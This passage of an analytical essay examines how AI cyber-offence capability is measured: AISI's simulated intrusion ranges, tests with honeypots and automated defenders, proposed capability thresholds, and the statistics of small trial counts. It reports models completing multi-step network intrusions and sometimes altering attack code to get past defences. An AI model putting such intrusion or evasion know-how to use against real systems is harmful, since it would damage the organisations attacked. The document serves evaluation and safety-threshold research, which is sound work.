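| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | Up to 10 million tokens |
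| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 5 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
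| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Median 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens, $168 |

Claude Mythos Preview's score doubled because AISI received a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office network. The model's name alone therefore doesn't identify which version AISI tested. AISI gives no reason for the change in GPT-5.5's score, and a difference of one run in ten could easily be chance.

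The zeros are not equally informative, because token budgets differed. GPT-4o had a tenth of the later models' budget. Claude Opus 4.5 had the full budget in only five runs, so its "0 of 15" mostly, or perhaps entirely, reflects its performance with the smaller one. Claude Opus 4.6 had the full budget in ten runs and completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, so its failure is much more informative.

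An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy. Excluding that run is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model, and counting it as a failure would only lower the completion rate to 92%. Both Astra models succeeded in every run that wasn't cut short, so they can be compared by time and cost but not by completion rate. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much.

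Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50, less than a third of the median. Some coverage also contrasted its five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 objects that this compares passing a test with building one, and leaves out how long human attackers would need.

No model in the table has a score on both ranges, so the table can't show how much harder Zero Energy is. AISI describes it as significantly harder but says it can't precisely quantify the difference. Testing one of the Astra models on The Last Ones wouldn't help much, because it would probably succeed nearly every time. Testing Claude Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would be more useful, because its success rate on The Last Ones is high enough for a drop to be visible.

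AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve them. This holds for the network AISI built, but the models might do worse on one with current patches, a working router and a security team. AISI also did not measure uplift.

### Tests with defenders and decoys

AgentCyberRange, built by Liu and colleagues at Fudan University, adds some of the missing defences. Its eight simulated company networks contain 156 internal machines in total, so the average network is about the size of The Last Ones. Many services have no vulnerability, and the model has to work out which ones are worth attacking. Depending on the network, the defences may include antivirus software, tools that watch for suspicious behaviour, or an operator who reacts to it. Some networks contain honeypots, which are decoy systems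 that legitimate users have no reason to touch.

Honeypots are useful for measurement because contact with one is a clear event that a program can record, so the tester doesn't need to judge whether a model was "stealthy". Liu and colleagues found that the six systems they tested sometimes altered their attack code to get past defences on individual machines. But the systems also triggered honeypots, left warning signs, and often failed at attacks that needed several steps. Their results also varied between runs. The researchers concluded that current systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers", but the strongest model they tested was GPT-5.5, so the results are weak evidence about the Astra models.

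The 31.7% success rate combines networks that had the defences with networks that didn't, so it doesn't measure how much the defences helped. Comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of the defences, because the networks also differ in other ways. The cleanest experiment would run the same model on the same network with the defences on and then off.

Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes an experiment in which an automated defender closed ports (the numbered channels through which programs accept connections) and changed network rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, and the company says its defender prevented every attack in several "military-grade" configurations. The size of the reduction depends on how often the attackers succeeded without the defender. A rate of 55% would be a large improvement from 100%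 but a small one from 60%.

Alias Robotics is promoting its own defensive technology, which is a reason for some caution about its results. They are plausible, though, because a model that has spent hours mapping a network may lose much of that work when the network changes. The wide range also suggests that "with an active defender" is too vague to be very useful by itself.

Tests of this kind also need to measure how much the defence disrupts normal work. An automated defender could reduce the attacker's success rate to zero by disconnecting every machine, but no company could work that way. Testers can simulate ordinary activity, such as employees opening files and sending email, and check that it continues while the defender is running.

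### A specification for comparable results

Two results against "hardened" targets would be much easier to compare if testers reported the following for each one:

- **Patches:** the date of the latest updates on each kind of system, and whether any successful run used a flaw that a newer update had fixed.
- **Configuration:** the security standard the builders followed, and every protection they left out or turned off.
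- **Separation:** the boundaries between the starting point and the objective, with a check before the first trial that each boundary works.
- **Planted flaws:** whether the builders left a route, and which route each successful run took.
- **Starting position:** whether the model begins outside or inside, with what credentials, information and internet access.
- **Detection:** which tools are running, whether they block actions or only raise alarms, and how many alarms each run caused.
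- **Response:** who or what responds, how quickly and with what powers, along with the model's success rate when the responder is switched off.
- **Success:** the exact objective, with separate counts for runs that went unnoticed and runs that did not, and the median time and cost.

Testers should also run at least one model on both targets, preferably one that succeeds only some of the time. If only one condition differs between the targets, such as the presence of a security team, a change in that model's success rate is evidence of how much that condition matters, but if several differ, the change is evidence only that one target was harder overall.

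A developer could then replace the word "hardened" with a short description. Zero Energy would be described as a small network with strong but incomplete controls, no planted attack route, no responders and an attacker who starts inside. This is clumsier, but a company with a security team and current patches could use it to see how its network differs from the one the models defeated.

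## From success rates to capability grades

Testers need a rule to turn a model's success rates, and what it succeeded against, into a level of ability. Both the rule and the choice of test can change the level a model is given. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 whose weights anyone can download, and found that it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short, self-contained tasks. On cyber ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6.

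### A test for each rung

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a series of cyber thresholds instead of a single one. The lowest is assisted multi-step operation, the next is autonomous vulnerability discovery, and the highest is autonomous end-to-end intrusion against hardened targets. Each threshold is meant to mark a change in the kind of thing models can do. The paper also ties the thresholds to tests that outsiders could run, so that a company's grade doesn't depend on its own claims.

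| Rung | Test | Numerical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted multi-step operation | The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate network | Full-chain completion rate distinguishable from zero, at 100 million tokens per trial |
| Autonomous vulnerability discovery | CyberGym, all 1,507 vulnerabilities | None |
| Autonomous intrusion against hardened targets | The Last Ones again | None |

Only the lowest rung has a numerical rule, which is that a model can sometimes finish the range. The paper rejects a cut-off such as a 5% completion rate because somebody would have to defend 5% against 3% or 10%, whereas the boundary between no completions and some is harder to dispute. It adds that this boundary marked a real change, since no model had finished the range before 2026. The first two that did, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, were also the models in which OpenAI and AISI had independently seen a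 significant advance.

These are decent reasons, but the binary rule still has a hidden cut-off. A model that finishes the range 2% of the time will probably show no completions in ten trials, so the number of trials determines how small a rate the rule can detect. The token budget matters too, which is why the paper fixes it along with the harness. The rule also gives the same grade to a model that finishes twice in ten attempts and one that finishes every time, so it works as a minimum standard but can't separate the strongest models.

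The test is also stricter than the rung's name suggests, because models attack The Last Ones without human help. A model that could guide a person through an intrusion but not finish one alone would score zero and miss the rung, even though the rung is supposed to cover assistance.

The same range also appears at the top of the ladder, because the paper calls it the end-to-end test as well. Perhaps a first completion is meant to mark the beginning of end-to-end ability, and a harder range will eventually mark the top. The Last Ones can't mark the top because it is weakly defended and nobody monitors it. Zero Energy is a much better candidate, though someone would still have to choose a completion rate for it.

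The discovery rung has a test, CyberGym, but no score that counts as reaching it. CyberGym measures whether AI can trigger known flaws, which falls short of discovering a flaw that nobody has reported. The paper judges that AI has already reached this rung for open-source software, but it bases this on TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days, rather than on CyberGym. That count has no denominator, so it can't be compared with a CyberGym success rate.

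A pass mark would be awkward to set anyway, because 50% would mean very different things under different test set-ups. According to the paper, the best result on the full CyberGym set is about 20%, from a 2025 study. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on part of the set using OpenAI's own harness, but the paper leaves this result out because the test was internal.

Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them may also need separate grades. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into a single index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites this analysis and notes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget was less clear. Such an index is good for ranking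 models but less useful for setting a threshold, because a seven-month lead over a trend doesn't correspond to any particular attack.

### Reading a level off a difficulty curve

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a rule for assigning a model a capability level from its results on many tasks of varying difficulty. Testers sort the tasks into difficulty bands, run each task several times, and calculate the share of successful attempts in each band. They plot these shares from the easiest band to the hardest. The model's level is the difficulty at which the curve falls below a preset success rate, such as 10%. Irregular expects a typical curve to start near 100%, fall across the middle bands, and end near zero.

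The 2025 test of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which used challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), gave a curve like this. The share of challenges solved, rather than the share of successful attempts, falls below 10% between medium and hard in both published tallies. The disputed success on a hard challenge therefore doesn't change the level, which is an advantage of reading the level off a curve.

The method depends on ranking the tasks correctly by difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* explains the company's 0-to-10 scoring system for this. A reviewer judges how hard it is to read the code, find the flaw and build the exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires. A formula then produces a total close to the score of the hardest component. Irregular compared these scores with human results on a small sample of 16 challenges from a 2023 competition. The scores accounted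 for 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it, with both measures on a logarithmic scale. Irregular warns, though, that a challenge's difficulty for a model may differ from its difficulty for a person.

A reviewer also has to know the flaw to score it. The system therefore can't be used for many of the challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's test suite of real phones, databases and other products, because nobody has planted a flaw in them and there may be none to find. The paper *FrontierCyber* describes how Irregular instead predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model runs, using features such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the product, and how many steps an attack would probably need. Irregular sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and checks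 the predictions against the results afterwards.

Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the suite:

| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Neither curve falls steadily. GPT-5.6 Sol's is nearly flat until it drops to zero, and GPT-6 Astra's is higher for Hard challenges than for Medium ones.

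At Irregular's example cut-off of 10%, both models get the grade Hard, even though GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as the other model. The grade depends only on the difficulty level at which a model's success rate drops below the cut-off, so the largest gain, from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, doesn't affect it.

At other cut-offs, a model can fail an easier level and pass a harder one. At 16%, GPT-5.6 Sol fails Easy and Medium but passes Hard. At 35%, GPT-6 Astra passes Easy, fails Medium, passes Hard and fails Elite, so its curve crosses the cut-off three times. A tester would grade the model Easy using the first crossing and Hard using the last. Irregular doesn't specify which crossing to use in its description of the method, presumably because it expects only one.

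Some of this could be chance. Irregular hasn't published the number of challenges in each band, but if Medium and Hard had 80 each and were equally difficult, a gap of nine points or more would appear nearly a quarter of the time. I find it harder to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's flat curve by chance.

If the bands tracked difficulty for models, success rates should decline at least somewhat between Easy and Hard, so the difficulty predictions are probably off. The suite also includes older software versions with known flaws, which Irregular says measure a different ability from finding new flaws. If one band has more of these older versions, the curve mixes two skills.

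Testers could merge neighbouring difficulty bands until success rates fall with each step up in difficulty. With Medium and Hard combined, GPT-6 Astra's success rate falls from 63% to between 30% and 39%, then to zero. Testers could also re-sort the challenges by how models performed on them. This would guarantee falling success rates for those models, so only models tested later could show whether the new order was right.

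Both grades also depend on the top band, Elite, which has few challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply that there are at most 26. A model with a 5% chance of solving each one would have at least a 25% chance of solving none.

Difficulty bands with the same name aren't equivalent across suites either. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models' success rate on the hard tier of its single-skill tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, scored 17% on FrontierCyber's Hard band. A FrontierCyber grade should also be reported with its date. Irregular warns against comparing a June run with a September run, even on the same version, because someone may have published a relevant flaw in between.

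### Difficulty as human working time

METR's time-horizon method replaces difficulty bands with the time a human expert needs for each task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Testers estimate it by fitting a curve to all the results, usually a logistic one:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human working time, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon if β is 1, and on tasks a sixteenth as long as its horizon if β is 0.5. A 50% horizon and an 80% horizon from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless both report β.

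The method makes the same assumption as Irregular's. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that a horizon is well defined only if success always falls as tasks take humans longer. The formula forces the fitted curve to fall, so a bump like the one in FrontierCyber would not appear in it.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks, using a more flexible curve. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cyber tasks could also have ranges of length over which difficulty barely changes, and thresholds set at evenly spaced horizons would then not represent equal steps in ability.

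At a model's 50% horizon, much of the 50% success rate comes from a mix of tasks that the model nearly always solves and tasks that it nearly always fails, rather than from solving each task about half the time. In METR's data, repeated runs of one model on one task all gave the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An attacker who fails against one target may therefore gain little by trying again, but could do well by moving to another.

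Researchers have applied the method to cyberattacks since 2025. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) estimated that the best models of the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes, which was doubling about every five months. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) later acknowledged that each model had made only one attempt per task. In April 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, put the horizon at about three hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm worked with ten security professionals and allowed two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, the horizon was 10.5 hours.

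Going from six minutes to three hours takes almost five doublings. The two estimates are ten months apart, which would imply a doubling every two months, but Lyptus found one every 5.7 months. Much of the jump must come from differences in the tasks, time estimates and budgets. The studies agree much more closely on growth rates than on horizons. This is fine for tracking progress but makes it harder to set a threshold, which needs an absolute level.

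AISI's May 2026 estimate, the newest for cyber, uses 80% reliability. At that level, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The human times are less certain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest.

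Claude Mythos Preview then succeeded on every attempt at AISI's longest tasks. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours, so it could no longer tell at what task length the model's success would begin to fall. These results might still be enough for a decision. METR's example framework, described earlier, sets its threshold at 50% success on eight-hour challenges. If a developer had adopted that framework and used AISI's tasks, Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold, whatever its exact horizon.

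The predicted success rate for longer attacks depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, compares the logistic curve with a simpler one in which every additional stretch of work multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. For a task ten times as long as a model's 50% horizon, the simpler curve gives a success rate of 0.1%, while the logistic curve with β at 1 gives 9%. The two curves agree at the horizon, so only results on much longer tasks could show which is more accurate.

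### Partial credit and the arithmetic of chains

A chain of independent steps would produce the simpler curve. If a model completes each step with probability p, it completes n steps with probability p^n. The table applies this formula to a 32-step attack like The Last Ones, assuming that a run ends at the first failed step.

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Full-chain completion |
|---|---|---|
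| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

As the success rate per step rises, the rate of full completion stays near zero over most of the range and then climbs quickly. An improvement from 80% to 90% per step would probably be invisible in ten trials if only full completions counted. An improvement from 95% to 98% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it raises full completion from about one run in five to one in two.

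The number of steps in an attack also affects when success rates begin to climb. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would finish a 10-step attack 60% of the time and a 100-step attack 0.6% of the time. This complicates the binary rung in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The first completion of The Last Ones marks a change in what models can do, but that change would have appeared earlier on a shorter range and later on a longer one.

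Real steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones. From that average, the simple model predicts about two completions in ten runs, but AISI observed none. That could be bad luck, or Opus 4.6 could have kept getting stuck at the same difficult stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* identifies lateral movement and getting data out of the network as the main bottlenecks.

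Steps in the same run also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a model finds a good approach in half its runs and then never fails, while in the other half it completes each step 90% of the time. Its average reliability is 95% per step, but it finishes 52% of runs, instead of the 19% expected if each step succeeded independently. Alternative routes also raise the success rate. A model with two independent ways into a network, each of which works half the time, gets in 75% of the time.

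Recovery from mistakes probably matters most. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time and cannot retry almost never finishes a 32-step attack. If it can notice a failure and try once more, it succeeds at each step 96% of the time and finishes 27% of runs. With a third try at each step, it finishes 77%. These figures assume that failed tries do no damage and that each new try has the same chance of success, which is optimistic. Even so, better recovery could take a model from almost never finishing an attack to usually finishing it, without the model learning any new techniques.

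Results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks, fit this explanation. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex was strong on single tasks but solved none of the scenarios. Irregular attributed this mainly to unreliable sequencing and adaptation over a long run rather than missing techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol later averaged 27%, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The two models differed much less on single-skill tasks, where average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51% to 52% on evasion.

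*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* keeps the multiplication but drops the assumption of independence. It multiplies the probability of success at each stage given that all earlier stages succeeded, which is exact. These probabilities are hard to measure, however. If only three of ten runs reach the last stage, the estimate for that stage rests on three runs. Testers could instead start the model at a late stage, but it would then lack whatever it would have learned in the earlier ones. The paper's worked example takes its stage estimates from a study of ransomware, and changing two of them moves the result from about 5% to about 12%.

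Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* scores the difficulty of multi-step scenarios with a formula that gives much more weight to the hardest step. It adds up the exponentials of the step scores and takes the logarithm, with a small correction for steps that score zero. A scenario with one step rated 7 and 31 steps rated 1 gets a combined score of 7.05, so the easy steps hardly count. But if a model completes each easy step 99% of the time, independently, it will fail at least one of them in 27% of runs. Irregular partly allows for this by adding up to two points for planning and coordination across the whole operation. It also publishes the score for each step, which is more useful than the total for finding where a model gets stuck.

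Partial credit shows a model's progress before it first completes a task in full. It is usually measured as the average number of steps completed, but FrontierCyber uses hidden markers instead. In one case, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If a model attacking through the browser mentions that name, it has probably obtained information the browser should have kept from it. Irregular records this as partial progress, separately from solved challenges.

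Step counts are also a flawed basis for grades. The designer decides what counts as a step, and splitting an easy step into three raises the score of every model that gets past it. Models with equal step counts can also differ in how often they complete the whole task. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists the same average of 22 steps for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but completion rates of two in ten and six in ten, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because the paper pairs the earlier Mythos Preview version's steps with the later version's completions. A model that completes 22 of the 32 steps still hasn't reached the protected database, although a real intruder who got that far might profit by selling the access.

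Completions are therefore a better basis for a threshold than steps, which are more useful as an early warning. On The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but neither model completed all the steps in any run.

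## How many trials a grade needs

Claude Opus 4.6 didn't finish The Last Ones in any of its ten trials, but a model that finishes the range one time in ten on average has a 35% chance of the same result. AISI often runs only about ten trials per model on its ranges, so luck can affect the results a lot. This effect is easy to calculate when one model repeats one task.

### Intervals for ten trials

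If every trial has the same probability of success, p, and no trial affects another, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k successes in n trials is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats repeated attempts by an AI agent in this way and gives each task its own success probability. The model suits a cyber range fairly well, because a trial by definition has a fresh start and fixed conditions. It stops being accurate if testers change the harness halfway through, or if one server fault ruins several runs.

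Testers know k and n and have to work back to p. A confidence interval is a range of values for p that is compatible with the result. The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, runs from p_L to p_U, which are the solutions of two equations:

Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) × p_L^i × (1 − p_L)^(n−i) = α/2

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p_U^i × (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = α/2

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The lower limit is then the success rate at which a model would get at least the observed number of successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the success rate at which it would get at most that number only 2.5% of the time. If there are no successes, the lower limit is zero. For ten trials that all fail, the second equation becomes (1 − p_U)^10 = 0.025, which gives an upper limit of 31%.

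The Wilson interval is an approximation that needs only one formula. Here p̂ is the observed rate, k/n, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A Bayesian tester instead starts with a prior, a distribution describing which rates seem plausible before the test. If the prior is a Beta(a, b) distribution, the updated distribution after k successes in n trials is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Setting a and b to 1 treats all rates as equally plausible. The middle 95% of the updated distribution, called a credible interval, has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the prior was reasonable.

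Most introductory courses teach a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which assumes that observed rates form a bell curve around the true rate. The table compares this normal approximation with the other three methods.

| Result | Normal approximation | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | −5% to 45% | 3% to 56% | 6% to 51% | 6% to 52% |
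| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 75% to 100% |

The normal approximation fails badly here. After ten failures it gives an interval of zero width at 0%, which would mean that the model can never succeed. After two successes in ten, its interval includes negative success rates. More seriously, its intervals miss the true rate far too often. If a model's true rate is 10%, the normal interval from ten trials contains it only 65% of the time, because it misses whenever all ten trials fail. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains it 99% of the time and the Wilson interval 93%.

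Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this problem by simulation. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using the bell curve when samples are large.) They drew 100 true success rates at random and simulated 200 sets of results for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per set. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary.

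Clopper–Pearson has an advantage for safety thresholds because its coverage never falls below the stated confidence level, whatever the true success rate. But the number of trials matters much more than the choice among the three sound methods. After six successes in ten trials, all three give intervals more than 50 percentage points wide.

### What an unbroken record proves

Testers usually need to know only whether the success rate is on one side of a threshold, such as below 5%. They can then put the whole 5% chance of error on that side, which lowers the upper limit after ten straight failures from 31% to 26%. To rule out a success rate of r this way, they need n straight failures, with n large enough that (1 − r)^n is no more than 0.05.

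| Claim, at one-sided 95% confidence | Trials needed with no successes | Trials needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is below 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Rate is below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Rate is below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Rate is below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The same numbers apply to reliability, with successes and failures swapped. Showing that a model succeeds at least 90% of the time takes 29 successes in a row, or 45 successes in 46 trials.

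*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists success rates for several models on The Last Ones and marks both 0 of 10 and 0 of 15 as "< 0.05", but neither result is enough to show that the true rate is below 5%. A model with a true rate of 5% would fail all ten trials 60% of the time and all fifteen 46% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limits on the success rate are 26% for 0 of 10 and 18% for 0 of 15. Only five of the fifteen runs in AISI's data had the token budget that the proposed threshold requires, and five failures give an upper limit of 45%.

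A Bayesian calculation leads to a similar conclusion. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 5% is still 57% after ten failures and 44% after fifteen. Someone who expected low rates before testing might use a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5%. This lowers the probability after ten failures to 23%, but much of the reassurance then comes from the prior rather than the test.

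Perfect records, such as those AISI reported for the two Astra models on Zero Energy, have the same weakness. The lower limit is 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12 and 72% for GPT-6 Astra's 11 of 11. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 28% chance of a perfect score over twelve trials. These results easily rule out a fluke, which matters most for a threshold, but they don't show that either model succeeds nearly every time.

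A reported zero means little without the number of trials. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 5 attempts on Zero Energy, the two-sided upper limit on its success rate would be 52%. With 30 failed attempts, it would be 12%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results published by AI developers and found that their denominators were counts of different things. For an OpenAI result, the denominator was the number of repeated runs on one task. For an Anthropic result, it was the number of tasks, each of which the model could attempt 30 times. A Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, with between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. Only the OpenAI result is directly a sample of trials in the binomial sense.

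The strength of the evidence from zero successes also depends on which two hypotheses the tester is comparing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures it with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a cyber model's true success rate is either 10% or 1%. Ten failures in ten trials would have a probability of 35% at the 10% rate and 90% at the 1% rate, so they would cut the odds in favour of 10% by a factor of 2.6. Exactly one success in ten would be stronger evidence, multiplying those odds by 4.2.

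Kaur also finds that a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. For judging whether a model produces harmful output 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 prompts with no harmful output provide 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output. At much lower rates, the single harmful output is stronger evidence, and eventually no practical number of trials is enough. Cyber ranges hit this limit sooner because a single trial can take many hours.

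Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by starting a model at each stage of an attack separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) derived an upper bound on the success rate for a model that fails every such trial. If a model fails ten times at each of four stages, the bound implies with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing all four in one uninterrupted run is at most 0.006%. Forty failures on the complete attack would rule out only rates above 9% at the same confidence.

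The gain depends on the strong assumptions that every stage is unavoidable and that the prepared starting points are at least as favourable as the situations a real attack would reach. The guarantee also weakens quickly if an attacker can keep partial progress between attempts. Current models pass many stages easily, so an all-failure record is usually available only for much weaker models.

### Telling two models apart

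*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* says that Claude Mythos Preview, with 6 completions in 10 trials, "substantially exceeds" GPT-5.5, with 2 in 10. Fisher's exact test measures how surprising this gap would be if the two models were equally good. There were 8 successes in the 20 trials, and randomly dividing those trials into two groups of ten would produce a split at least this uneven 17% of the time (p = 0.17), well above the customary 5% cut-off.

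Even if the true rates were 20% and 60%, an experiment with ten trials per model would reach that 5% cut-off only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers would need roughly 23 to 28 trials of each model, depending on the statistical test.

Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is cautious. It is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors that assume one model almost always succeeds and the other almost always fails. With uniform priors, there is a 96% probability that Mythos Preview has the higher rate, so it is reasonable to bet on it, although a 95% credible interval for the difference still includes zero. The two methods measure different things, and neither is enough to state the size of the gap with confidence.

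AISI's later figure of 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 makes the evidence for a difference even weaker (p = 0.37). By the same calculation, the scores of the two Mythos Preview versions, 3 in 10 and 6 in 10, could easily differ by chance. The newer version's completions of Cooling Tower are additional evidence that it really improved.

The counts are also weaker evidence of a sudden change in ability than they seem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* justifies its lowest rung partly by the fact that models went from no completions to some. GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 trials and Opus 4.6 completed 0 of 10, but that difference gives p = 0.47, so these trials can't establish that GPT-5.5 was better. The newer Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10, which gives p = 0.01 when compared with Opus 4.6. The change was probably real, since step counts rose too, but ten trials per model are too few to show which model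 it began with.

Smaller differences take far more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives 356 trials per system as the number needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Distinguishing 20% from 30%, the two published figures for GPT-5.5, would take 294. Evaluators are unlikely to run a cyber range that many times just to rank two models, so grades should not depend on differences this small.

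### A rule that one success always satisfies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes that a model reaches the lowest rung when the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on its completion rate exceeds zero. The stated purpose is to stop a single noisy result from deciding the grade. But the lower limit exceeds zero after any success, so a single success is still enough to reach that rung.

Requiring the lower confidence limit to be above zero is equivalent to requiring at least one completion in n trials, so calculating the interval adds nothing. After one success, the lower limit is the true rate at which the probability of at least one success is 2.5%. That rate must be above zero, because a model with a true rate of zero can never succeed. One success in 10 trials gives a lower limit of 0.25%, and one in 1,000 gives 0.0025%. A stricter confidence level makes the limit smaller but never zero.

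One argument for the rule is that a single genuine completion proves the true success rate isn't zero. An incapable model can't finish the range by luck alone, so a false alarm would require something like a scoring error.

However, a capable model can fail to reach the rung through bad luck. The chance that the rule misses a model in ten trials is 60% if the model's true completion rate is 5%, 35% if it is 10%, and 11% if it is 20%. To have an even chance of reaching the rung, a model needs a true completion rate of 6.7% with ten trials, or 1.2% with 59.

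The paper requires testers to register the number of trials in advance but does not specify what that number should be. A developer that hoped to avoid the rung could register only five trials, and a model with a 10% success rate would fail all five 59% of the time. A conscientious developer that ran a hundred trials would be much more likely to trigger safeguards with the same model.

### Rules with a cut-off above zero

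The number of trials creates a cut-off even if none is stated, so it is better to state one and choose the number of trials to match. A stated cut-off such as 5% is still open to the dispute that the paper wanted to avoid. The table gives the probability that each of five rules would trigger safeguards. The last four rules use a 5% cut-off.

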